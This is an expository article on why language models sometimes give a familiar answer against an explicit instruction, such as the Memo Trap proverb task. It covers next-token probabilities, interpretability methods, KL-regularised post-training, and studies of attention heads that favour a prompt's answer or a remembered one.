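# Instruction Overrides in Language Models: Competing Processes or One Next-Token Distribution?

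## What happens when a language model overrides an instruction?

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to do what its users ask. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. A model usually follows the instructions in its prompt, the text it receives, but sometimes it gives a familiar answer even though the prompt explicitly asks for something else. This is an *instruction override*. The familiar answer is the *prepotent response*, the one that training or habit makes most likely when no instruction opposes it. Psychologists use the same term for habits that a person has to hold back to follow a rule.

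People commonly describe an override in one of two ways. Some say that two processes inside the model favored different words and the wrong process determined the output. Others say that the model computed a single set of probabilities for the next word, and the familiar word had the highest probability. They disagree partly about what happens inside the network and partly about what a word like "conflict" means.

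### The Memo Trap and later tests

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that it drew 99 submissions, and 11 of them won prizes. One winner was Memo Trap, by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu. A typical item asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and then supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The test compares the probabilities the model gives to "heavy" and to "fonder", the saying's usual ending, so random guessing would score 50%. There are 936 items, and crowd workers who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time.

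Most families of models got steadily worse at this as they grew. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Google's PaLM recovered a little at its largest size. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that its accuracy fell from 54.6% at 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 33.5% at 8 billion and 31.0% at 62 billion, then rose to 40.2% at 540 billion. McKenzie and colleagues concede that the task has a weakness, because a model that picks the remembered word may be starting a longer sentence that would still obey the instruction. An example is "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the luggage grow heavy."

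Those results come from older models. Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports Memo Trap results for three of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini became more accurate the longer they reasoned. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when it switched to extended reasoning, and its accuracy then stayed flat as the reasoning got longer.

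Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) provide a cleaner measurement in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They told Qwen3.5 models of five sizes to pick an incorrect option, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to give twice the answer to a sum. Using only the items that a model got right under the ordinary instruction, they counted how often it gave the same answer after being told to do otherwise. Without that restriction, a model that cannot do the task would look obedient. On a school reading-comprehension test, the rate fell from 95.7% in the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) to 4.2% in the largest (27 billion). One arithmetic dataset was an exception, because the 27-billion model gave the ordinary answer more often than the 9-billion one.

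Larger models do better here, whereas they did worse in the Memo Trap. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the contest's models had not been trained to follow instructions, while all the Qwen models had, and the tasks also differ.

Larger and more recent models still show the habit. In the Stroop task, a person has to name the colour of a word that itself names a different colour. In the text version in *CogBattery* (2026), models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour agreed to 55.5% when they did not, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The gap was much smaller in models with 27 billion parameters or more.

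In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered riddles correctly, all without extended reasoning. The better a riddle was memorised, the more likely the models were to fail its altered version. No instruction told them to depart from the usual answer, so these are not strictly instruction overrides, but the tendency to give the remembered answer looks much the same.

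Models can also fail on familiar text without reverting to the words they remember. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026), Mensa, Zane and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between four false endings to an Italian proverb and the option "none of the others". Meta's Llama 4 Maverick could complete 88% of the proverbs from memory but chose correctly on only 6% of these questions. Most models erred mainly by choosing a literal synonym of the true ending, which was not among the options. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes cases closer to the Memo Trap, in which reasoning models capable of following an unusual instruction slip back into a familiar line of reasoning.

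### From prompt to next word

Suppose a model receives the Memo Trap prompt. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's *embedding*, a long list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. This vector is the initial value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position to which every later layer adds its output.

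Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two main parts. The attention part consists of many *attention heads*. At the last position, "grow", a head scores how well that position matches each earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and copies over a weighted mixture of information from the earlier positions. This is how the word "heavy" in the instruction can affect what follows "grow". The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. Researchers often find that MLPs help to retrieve stored facts, though the roles of the two parts are not cleanly separated.

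Both parts add their output to the residual stream and erase nothing by default. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the final state as a sum:

final vector = embedding + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + (the same for layer 2) + …

The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Importantly, it also doesn't show that each layer's output depends on what earlier layers have added.

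At the last position the *unembedding* matrix converts the final vector into one raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into the *next-token distribution*, the probabilities of every possible next token given the text so far:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose, ignoring all other tokens, that the familiar word "fonder" has a logit of 14 and "heavy" has a logit of 12. Their relative probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so "fonder" is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as "heavy", which gives 88% against 12%. If one component then raises the logit for "heavy" by 3, to 15, the logit for "fonder" stays at 14, but its probability falls to 27% and that of "heavy" rises to 73%.

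Finally, a program outside the network picks a token. If it always takes the most probable one, the first set of scores gives "fonder" every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, "heavy" appears about 12% of the time. So the same network state can lead to an override on one run and obedience on the next. The program adds the chosen token to the text and the calculation starts again. Written reasoning can therefore help, because each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one.

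A word's familiar meaning can narrow the correct answer's lead over other answers without changing the model's output. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave models a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asked for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. In Google's small Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the log-probability of "forest" exceeded that of the familiar associate "hospital" by 8.03, making "forest" about 3,000 times as probable. When the neutral word "class" replaced "doctor", the margin was 16.78, or about 19 million to one. "Forest" was more probable both times, so accuracy would be the same, but the familiar meaning of "doctor" had reduced the margin by more than half. All 11 models Wang tested showed such a loss on average. An override happens when a loss of this kind is large enough to change which token is most probable.

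### Ways of looking inside

To find out which components raised the score of "fonder", researchers need to go beyond the output. Six methods supply most of the evidence.

*Logit attribution* measures how much a single component adds directly to the logit for "fonder". Because the final vector is a sum, one can pass that component's share through the unembedding separately. The result is approximate unless one holds the scale fixed in the rescaling step, and it leaves out the component's indirect effects through the input of later components. The *logit lens* applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the network. It might show that "fonder" leads in the middle layers and "heavy" only near the end. But Barez and colleagues warn that middle layers may store information in a form the unembedding does not fit, and that a token one can read out at some layer may play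 no part in the computation.

In *ablation*, researchers remove a component's output, or replace it with zero or an average, and measure the change. If the probability of "fonder" drops, the component was helping to produce it on that prompt. If nothing changes, the component may still have mattered, since other components can carry the same information or make up for the loss. A result on one kind of prompt also may not hold for another. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found this even for the "context heads" and "memory heads" that earlier work had sorted by whether they favour the prompt's answer or the remembered one.

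*Activation patching* runs the model on two prompts and copies an internal activation from one run into the other. Wang used it on redefinitions such as "small means big" in five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, copying from a run in which a neutral word replaced the familiar one. Copying activations at three places (the word being defined, its new meaning, and the later mention of the word) restored between 92% and 106% of the lost margin. Wang then took the activation for the new meaning from an unrelated item. The logit of the familiar answer still fell, but recovery dropped in every case tested, because the right answer lost much more support than under the matching patch.

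That is good evidence that the model has to retain the new answer as well as suppress the familiar one, but weaker evidence about where any competition between them takes place. Two of the three patched positions contain different words in the two prompts, so patching them in an early layer is nearly the same as swapping the words themselves.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the prompt asks for an unusual ending. If the probe predicts accurately, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to read, but the model may not use it. Some of the accuracy may come from the classifier itself, so careful studies also train the probe on random labels for comparison.

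In *steering*, researchers add a direction to the model's activations, or set its value, and observe how behaviour changes. If pushing along some direction makes the model write "heavy", that direction can control the behaviour. But the model may also represent the instruction in other ways, and may not rely on that direction when it isn't being steered.

Even a well-tested explanation tends to be partial. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit (a set of connected components) typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

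### What training changes

While a model answers a prompt its weights stay fixed. Training is what set them, and it has two broad stages.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge collection of text, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Each time the text includes "absence makes the heart grow fonder", for example, the model becomes more likely to predict "fonder" after "absence makes the heart grow". Pretraining text also contains requests followed by answers that comply with them, so the model learns some ability to follow instructions at this stage. But Farajidizaji and Raina point out that learning to produce plausible continuations does not guarantee that a model will work out what a user wants and do it.

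In post-training, developers fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of instructions with good responses, and often use human judgements of its answers as a further training signal. The standard recipe adjusts the model's existing weights, which changes how its existing components respond to a prompt. It adds no separate module to check each word against the instruction before the model outputs it.

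Post-training has had mixed effects on overrides. One of the other contest tasks asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included, and larger models tend to correct the mistake. McKenzie and colleagues found that this trend was stronger in two model series fine-tuned on human feedback. However, Wang's more recent comparison found less interference from the familiar meaning in instruction-tuned models than in comparable base models. The tasks differ, so the results don't flatly contradict each other, but it would be a mistake to attribute the habit of overriding instructions to pretraining and the restraint to post-training.

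### Two descriptions and three questions

McKenzie and colleagues explain the Memo Trap by distinguishing what a model learned in pretraining from what its prompt supplies. When the two disagree, they suggest, larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining. The *competing-processes view* goes further and holds that distinct processes inside the model push towards different outputs, one towards "fonder" and another towards "heavy", and that an override occurs when one outweighs the other. An advantage of this view is that it gives researchers something to look for. If it is right, they should be able to weaken one process and leave the other working, and so predict which prompts will go wrong.

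The *one-distribution view* holds that an override is only a high probability for the disobedient continuation in a single conditional distribution, with no separate controller that failed. The model conditions on the instruction just as it conditions on the opening of the saying. On this view, the model failed the Memo Trap simply because the instruction shifted the probabilities too little. The view assumes no hidden processes, fits the way the model is trained, and applies unchanged to prompts where the model obeys. Whether a single output distribution rules out separate processes earlier in the computation is another question.

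Both views accept the test results and the arithmetic of logits. The disagreement becomes easier to handle once three questions are kept apart.

A transformer has many components, and on any given prompt some will raise the logit for "fonder" and others the logit for "heavy". Sorting them into two groups after the fact doesn't show that the groups are distinct processes. That requires more evidence, for instance that each group works as a unit and does the same job on other prompts.

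Suppose one process raises the score of "fonder", another raises the score of "heavy", and neither affects the other. The softmax then compares the total scores. Some would call this competition, others addition followed by a comparison. The case for competition would be stronger if one process actively suppressed the other.

Opposed processes could exist inside a network without the model itself being conflicted. The muscles that bend an arm pull against those that straighten it, and nobody concludes that the arm's owner is conflicted. Calling the model conflicted is a claim about the whole system, perhaps that it has aims or commitments that clash. Measurements of its parts will not settle that claim without some account of what having an aim involves.

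## Does having one output distribution rule out separate processes?

Set out as an argument, the one-distribution view runs like this:

1. Given a prompt, a model with fixed weights computes one next-token distribution.
2. When an override occurs, the familiar response was probable under that distribution.
3. Nothing else in the model issued a command that the output then disobeyed.

Therefore an override is only a probable output, and no separate process lost.

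Premise 1 is true of the models discussed here. Premise 2 is nearly as safe, although random sampling will occasionally pick an improbable word.

Premise 3 could mean that no part of the network holds the rule "end in 'heavy'" and imposes it on the rest. That is plausible, since the only command in the Memo Trap came from the user and reached the model as a few more tokens. But the premise could also mean that nothing in the network pushed towards "heavy" separately from whatever pushed towards "fonder". The conclusion needs this stronger claim. Premises 1 and 2 don't establish it, and neither does the first reading, since two processes can favour different words without either controlling the other.

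### Writers who come close to the view

Several writers accept much of the argument, but most don't draw its conclusion. Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that someone who types "Twinkle twinkle" into a model is really asking which words are most likely to follow those two in public text, so "little star" is an accurate answer. The Memo Trap looks like a simple extension of this, since "fonder" is a good answer to what usually follows "Absence makes the heart grow" but doesn't do what the user asked. Shanahan calls it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what such a model does.

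Shanahan, however, was asking whether words like "know" and "believe" suit these systems, and the article leaves open what mechanisms produce the predictions. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denies having meant that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor. That note defines a bare language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a distribution, and very different devices can compute the same function.

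More recent statements are blunter. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says hidden text in a document can hijack a model because the model makes no distinction between data and instructions, and "there is only ever 'next token'". Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, write that language models "are probability distributions", which become complete systems only with a prompt and a method of choosing tokens. They also count the output distribution as an objective part of a model's mechanism, which leaves room for other parts. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) treats a transformer as a proxy for a token distribution, and its definitions apply to that distribution however a machine represents it. This is a reasonable way to study text, but it deliberately leaves out the model's internal mechanism.

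McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, give the view more empirical content. They start from Bayes' rule. The output that maximises P(output | input) also maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term is how probable the output is in general, regardless of the input. If a model is unsure which output fits the input, that term can determine its answer, even in a task where only one answer is correct. McCoy and colleagues tested this with a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. GPT-4 is an old model now, but *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in o1, OpenAI's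 early reasoning model. o1 did much better overall, but it was still more accurate on probable material and used less reasoning there.

This version of the view predicts that overrides will be most common where the familiar answer is very common in text and the model is least certain how the instruction applies. (A similar calculation could cover uncertainty about which task the user meant.) That prediction doesn't follow merely from the fact that models predict tokens. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact alone can't explain why the baseball model is bad at answering questions about eggs. It also can't explain why a model follows the instruction in one prompt and overrides it in another, since the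 model predicts the next token both times. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) similarly argues, in reply to critics, that next-token prediction describes how a model produces its output but doesn't let researchers predict how that output will vary with experimental conditions.

### Post-training as reweighting

A result about reinforcement learning shows how the one-distribution view can account for post-training without a separate mechanism for obeying instructions. Post-training adds no new module, but it might still turn some existing components into such a mechanism, which might seem to count against the view.

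In this kind of training the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. If reward were the only consideration, the ideal model would put all its probability on the single best response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. To prevent it, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The distribution that maximises expected reward minus this penalty is

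p\*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, p₀ is the pretrained model's probability, r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal model multiplies each pretrained probability by a factor that grows with the reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

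Suppose the pretrained model gives the familiar word a probability of 0.9 and the instructed word 0.1, and that r/β is higher by 2 for the instructed word. If the familiar word's reward is zero, the two weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.64, gives the familiar word about 55% and the instructed word 45%. Even though the instructed word had the higher reward and training reached its optimum, a program that always takes the most probable token would still produce the override every time.

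| Advantage of the instructed word in r/β | Weight of familiar word | Weight of instructed word | Probability of familiar word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.01 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 5.46 | 14% |

The instructed word becomes more likely than the familiar one once its advantage exceeds the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Halving β doubles the advantage, which in this example cuts the familiar word's probability from 55% to 14%. How often a model overrides an instruction could therefore depend on how closely its developers kept it to its pretrained state.

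This is probably the best case for the one-distribution view, because it produces an override without anything breaking down or being overruled. The case is idealised, though. Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces the ideal distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that such limiting results are only suggestive about real training, where an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early.

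The formula gives the probabilities that the ideal model outputs, and a network could produce them with any number of parts. The formula's two factors therefore don't have to correspond to two processes, one for memory and one for obedience. For the same reason, the formula can't show that there is only one process.

Shanahan holds that a fine-tuned model still models the distribution of tokens in human language, though a "slightly skewed" version of it. In the example above, the skew is more than slight, since it multiplies the odds of the instructed word by 7.4, but the result is still a distribution. Grzankowski and colleagues think post-training matters more. They compare it to what happened with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to refine it as one. On their account, a model optimised to answer questions has become a question answerer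 as well as a predictor. Even if they are right, the new function need not come from a new part of the model.

### Two machines with the same outputs

Two hypothetical machines complete the Memo Trap prompt with either "fonder" or "heavy". The first is a lookup table with a row for each possible prompt, and the row for this one lists 88% for "fonder" and 12% for "heavy". The second has two modules. Its saying module reads only the opening of the proverb and gives "fonder" a score of 14 and "heavy" a score of 7. Its instruction module reads only the instruction and adds 5 to the score for "heavy". The totals are 14 and 12, which the softmax turns into the same 88% and 12%.

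If we fill in the rest of the table by running the modular machine on every prompt it can accept, no test of outputs can tell the table from the machine. Both give one distribution per prompt, both make "fonder" probable in this example, and neither contains a commander. But only the modular machine has two separate processes that favour different words. So the conclusion of the one-distribution argument does not follow from its premises, unless premise 3 already assumes it.

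The machines do differ when someone changes their internals. Disconnecting the instruction module raises the probability of "fonder" to 99.9%, but it also stops the machine from following instructions about every other proverb. Changing one row of the table affects only one prompt. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations can match in everything one observes and still differ under intervention.

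The outputs of a modular machine also don't show whether its instruction module supports its own word or suppresses the rival. Suppose the module subtracted 5 from "fonder" instead of adding 5 to "heavy". The scores would be 9 and 7, but the gap would still be 2, so the probabilities would be the same.

Real networks can differ in this way too. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture is a complete record of its behaviour. The researchers also drew the activity of every hidden neuron as a picture, which showed that the networks were radically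 different inside. The evolved network had something close to a separate component for each feature of the image, while the other had scattered and mixed the features. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved network was far better at changing one meaningful feature at a time.

These are toy networks that draw pictures, but Holtzman and Tan cite related research in which small transformers learned more than one strategy for modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

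Full-sized language models can't literally be lookup tables of this kind. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that any model with a finite vocabulary and context window is equivalent to a table of transitions from one stretch of text to the next. They extracted the whole 14-row table for a tiny model with two symbols and a window of three. GPT-3's table would have about 10^9632 non-zero entries, which it could not have learned one at a time from its roughly 5 × 10^11 training tokens.

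Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites behavioural evidence that internal representations drive at least some of what these models do. In one experiment, a model was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with a quarter of the tree of possible games missing. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. In another, a model saw sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names and then had to name new codes. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, and 36% when the researchers had systematically rotated all the pairs, but only 13% when they had shuffled them at random. A table of remembered pairs would not explain that pattern. However, these results are not evidence for two competing processes, because a single integrated process could generalise just as well.

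### People have conditional distributions too

The same argument fails for people. In the Stroop task, for example, an observer could record how often people give each answer to each stimulus and summarise their behaviour as one conditional distribution over responses. This would not show that people lack separate systems for reading words and recognising colours.

A defender can correctly point out that a model computes its output distribution, whereas a person's is an observer's summary. Everything affecting the model's next token therefore has to pass through a single set of scores. But everything that affects a person's speech also has to pass through one mouth. Meeting at a single output tells us little about how separate the influences were beforehand.

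### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The *computational* level concerns the problem the system solves and the ideal solution, and next-token prediction belongs here. The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations and steps by which the system approximates that solution. The *implementation* level concerns what physically carries out those steps, which for a network means its weights and units. In Marr's example of a cash register, the rules of arithmetic fix the total, regardless of the order of the items, but many procedures can compute it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) also stresses that more than one algorithm can achieve the same computational goal.

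In these terms, the one-distribution view describes an override at the computational level. The competing-processes view describes it at the algorithmic level, and also at the implementation level when it includes particular attention heads. Both could be true of the same override. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that algorithm and implementation are not clearly separate in neural networks, but both views could still be true, because a list of output probabilities is not a description of either.

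In a footnote, McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at Marr's computational level and decline to claim that models actually calculate a prior and a likelihood. Elsewhere they attribute GPT-4's failures to a conflict between next-word prediction and the task at hand. This conflict is between what the developers trained the system to do and what the user wants from it, and it could exist in a system without competing parts.

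The step from "it only predicts tokens" to "it has no competing processes" is an example of what *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the Redescription Fallacy. The same reasoning would show that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. The inference about language models works only with a further premise, that a system that only predicts tokens cannot have competing processes. Grzankowski and colleagues add that the reduction has no natural stopping point. If "only next-token prediction" ruled out separate processes, "only linear algebra" would rule out next-token prediction.

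### The need for evidence about parts

A defender of the one-distribution view can accept all this and still reasonably reply that the outputs fit whether or not the model contains two processes. Someone who says that a memory process overrode an instruction process is making a specific claim about the network's internals and should be able to support it.

That seems right, but the same point applies to the claim that there was no separate process, which is also a claim about the inside of the network. The view is defensible only if it is limited to the claim that an override by itself gives no reason to believe in rival processes.

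Outputs can still hint at the mechanism that produced them. Ku and colleagues describe how models that handle both images and text have trouble finding an object defined by a combination of features, such as colour and shape, as the number of other objects grows. The models also attach one object's features to another. These errors suggest that the models process several objects at once and that the objects interfere with each other. A pattern of overrides across many prompts might likewise favour one account of the mechanism, though another mechanism could always produce the same pattern.

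Better evidence has to come from inside the model, and Ku and colleagues insist that researchers get it by intervening, because information that a probe can read may play no part in the behaviour. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes such methods as still far from explaining everything these models do. Researchers would also have to decide what findings would justify calling two processes distinct.

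They may also find many partly overlapping processes, which neither view describes well. Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training often splits one concept into several disconnected pieces and tangles them with unrelated concepts. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change the colour of someone's hair might also change the foliage behind them. If a language model handles instructions and remembered phrases in this way, removing the processes that favour "fonder" might also damage its ability to follow the instruction.

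## Which parts of a model favour the prompt's answer, and which the remembered one?

Most evidence from inside models comes from a simpler case than an instruction override. Researchers put a false statement into the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital of Poland. The model learned "Warsaw" in training, while "London" comes from the prompt, so the two answers have different sources, as "fonder" and "heavy" do in the Memo Trap. Usually there is no instruction about which to give, so neither answer is disobedient. Researchers can swap in thousands of other countries and cities while keeping everything else the same.

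In 2023 and 2024, three groups reported attention heads that favour either the prompt's answer or the remembered one. Later tests have mostly confirmed that changing such heads can change the answer, but they have given much less support to the idea that each head has one fixed job.

### One head and the capital of Poland

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested Pythia and GPT-2, two families of older open models, on 62,992 prompts made by pairing every country with the capitals of other countries. The more often a country's name appeared in Pythia's training text, the more often the model gave the true capital. A false capital with a common name, such as Beijing, displaced the true one less often than one with a rare name, such as Palikir. Larger models gave the true capital more often, just as they more often gave the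 usual endings in the Memo Trap.

The researchers used logit attribution to find which of Pythia-1.4b's 384 attention heads were responsible. For each head, they took its direct contribution to the logit for "London" and subtracted its direct contribution to the logit for "Warsaw". Some heads consistently favoured one city or the other across 200 sample prompts. The researchers then scaled the information one of these heads copies, without changing which positions it copies from, and looked for the head and scaling factor with the largest effect.

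The best result came from applying a multiplier of −0.7 to the seventh head in layer 15, which the paper calls a memory head. Over the full set of prompts, the share of answers naming the prompt's city rose from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%), and the share naming the remembered city fell from 43% to 4%. At least 21 percentage points of the rise must have come from prompts where the model had previously named neither city.

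A negative multiplier reverses the head's effect, which changes the result more than switching the head off. Suppose the head normally adds 3 to Warsaw's lead over London. Switching it off removes those 3. Multiplying its output by −0.7 makes it subtract 2.1, for a total change of 5.1. So the experiment shows that this head can control the answer, but it overstates the head's normal contribution.

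Shifting the model towards remembered answers was much harder. Turning the memory head up, or turning down a head that favours the prompt's city, raised remembered answers by only about 6 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because MLPs help store facts. An explanation based on one memory head opposing one context head would then be incomplete, since much of the support for "Warsaw" would come from outside both.

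The head's role also turned out to be narrow. When the researchers broke its weights down into the directions it writes most strongly, many of the words it promotes were geographical, so it seems to supply place names rather than truth in general. They then tried the same heads and multipliers on CounterFact, a collection of facts about companies, people, dates and other subjects. Remembered answers became rarer, but so did the prompt's answers, and the model produced more answers that were neither. If the head belonged to a general memory process, weakening it should have left the copying of the prompt's answer intact on these facts, as it did on capitals.

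### Favouring the fact by lowering its rival

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, built 10,000 prompts from CounterFact. A typical one is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The word "Redefine" is at least a hint of an instruction, so a model that then writes "Apple" comes fairly close to overriding one. GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, favoured the prompt's word in 96% of cases.

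The researchers used the logit lens to track both words through the network. In the early layers, "Apple" was easiest to read at the position of the subject, "iPhone", and "Google" at its own position. Later layers moved information about both words to the last position, mainly through attention. Both logits rose to around 15 by the end, and the logit for "Google" began to rise clearly above that for "Apple" after the fifth of the twelve layers.

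Several heads in the second half of the network strongly favoured "Google". Two others, L10H7 and L11H10 (the labels give layer and head), accounted for about 70% of head contributions in favour of "Apple". These two attended mostly to "Google" rather than "iPhone", and lowered the logit for "Google" by an average of 1.13 and 1.05 respectively. They contributed less to the logit for "Apple" than a typical head in those layers. Ortu and colleagues note that McDougall and colleagues had already identified the same two heads as suppressors of copying.

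When the researchers removed both heads, true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, so most of GPT-2's few true answers had depended on those heads. They then multiplied each head's attention from the last position to "Google" by five. This changed two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values and raised true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three values raised true answers from 30% to 50%.

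These heads lower the logit of "Google" when they attend to the word, so more attention to it makes "Google" less likely. Multiplying that attention by five would lower the logit by a further 8.7 if the heads' whole effect on it came from that one position and nothing else in the network reacted. "Apple" then often becomes the more likely answer without any increase in its own logit.

Yu and colleagues had found it hard to make a model return to the remembered answer. Ortu and colleagues did it by changing two numbers, and attributed the difference to their wider range of topics, the framing of the prompts, or the precision of their intervention. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to reproduce both results and reconcile them with the work on copy suppression.

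Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They first found that GPT-2's top prediction was the true word for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, although every prompt was supposed to concern a fact the model knew. After they repaired the prompt sets, the main findings still held in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, including the finding that the two heads work by suppressing the copied word.

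They then replaced the repeated sentence with the question "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". Without any intervention, GPT-2 gave the true answer 49.8% of the time, compared with 5% on the original form. Rewording the prompt therefore increased true answers about as much as multiplying the two attention values did. The original prompts made copying unusually easy, since the model only had to finish a sentence it had just seen.

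Combining the new wording with the stronger attention gives the clearest evidence of how the two heads work.

| GPT-2 small | True answers | Copied answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence, attention × 5 | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question, attention × 5 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

In the question form, the intervention eliminated nearly 2,000 copied answers, but true answers rose by only 593. In the remaining cases the model gave some other answer, as would be expected if the heads suppress a word without supplying a replacement. When the prompt repeated the sentence, the true word was usually the next most likely, so the heads appeared to recall facts.

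Some of the answers that seemed to be recalled may have come from the prompt itself. More than half of the prompts concern vehicles or electronics, and these mostly ask which company makes a product whose name already contains the answer, such as the Honda Aviator or Microsoft Office 2007. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject and found that the stronger attention made true answers outnumber copied ones in only three categories: vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms. In every other category, copied answers were still more common.

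Changing attention heads had far less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. The researchers switched off the one head that strongly favoured the copied word, and separately multiplied by five the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true word. Each change raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. The researchers suggest that Llama may use more heads to choose between the two words, or that the logit lens may have failed to find the heads that matter. About half of the final logit for both words appeared in Llama's last layer, which gives some reason to doubt the logit lens here.

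### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) make the most general claim in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They argue that middle and late layers contain *memory heads*, which retrieve what the model learned in training, and *context heads*, which retrieve what the prompt says. In their account, the conflict arises where the model combines the two kinds of information.

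The experiments started with whole parts of the network and narrowed to single heads. In GPT-2 XL, disabling the MLPs in the early layers had a large effect on the answer, while disabling those in the late layers had little or none. Attention at the last position was crucial in the middle and late layers. The next experiment blocked attention from the last position to particular words in prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:". When the model answered "Paris", blocking its attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, and blocking its attention to the first "France" made "Paris" less probable. The model seems to retrieve the remembered capital from the country's name and the false capital from the city's name.

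In a variation, the prompt first gave the true capital and then the false one. GPT-2 XL favoured the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it now copied that answer from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the country's name. So a model can produce the same answer by different mechanisms, depending on what else the prompt contains.

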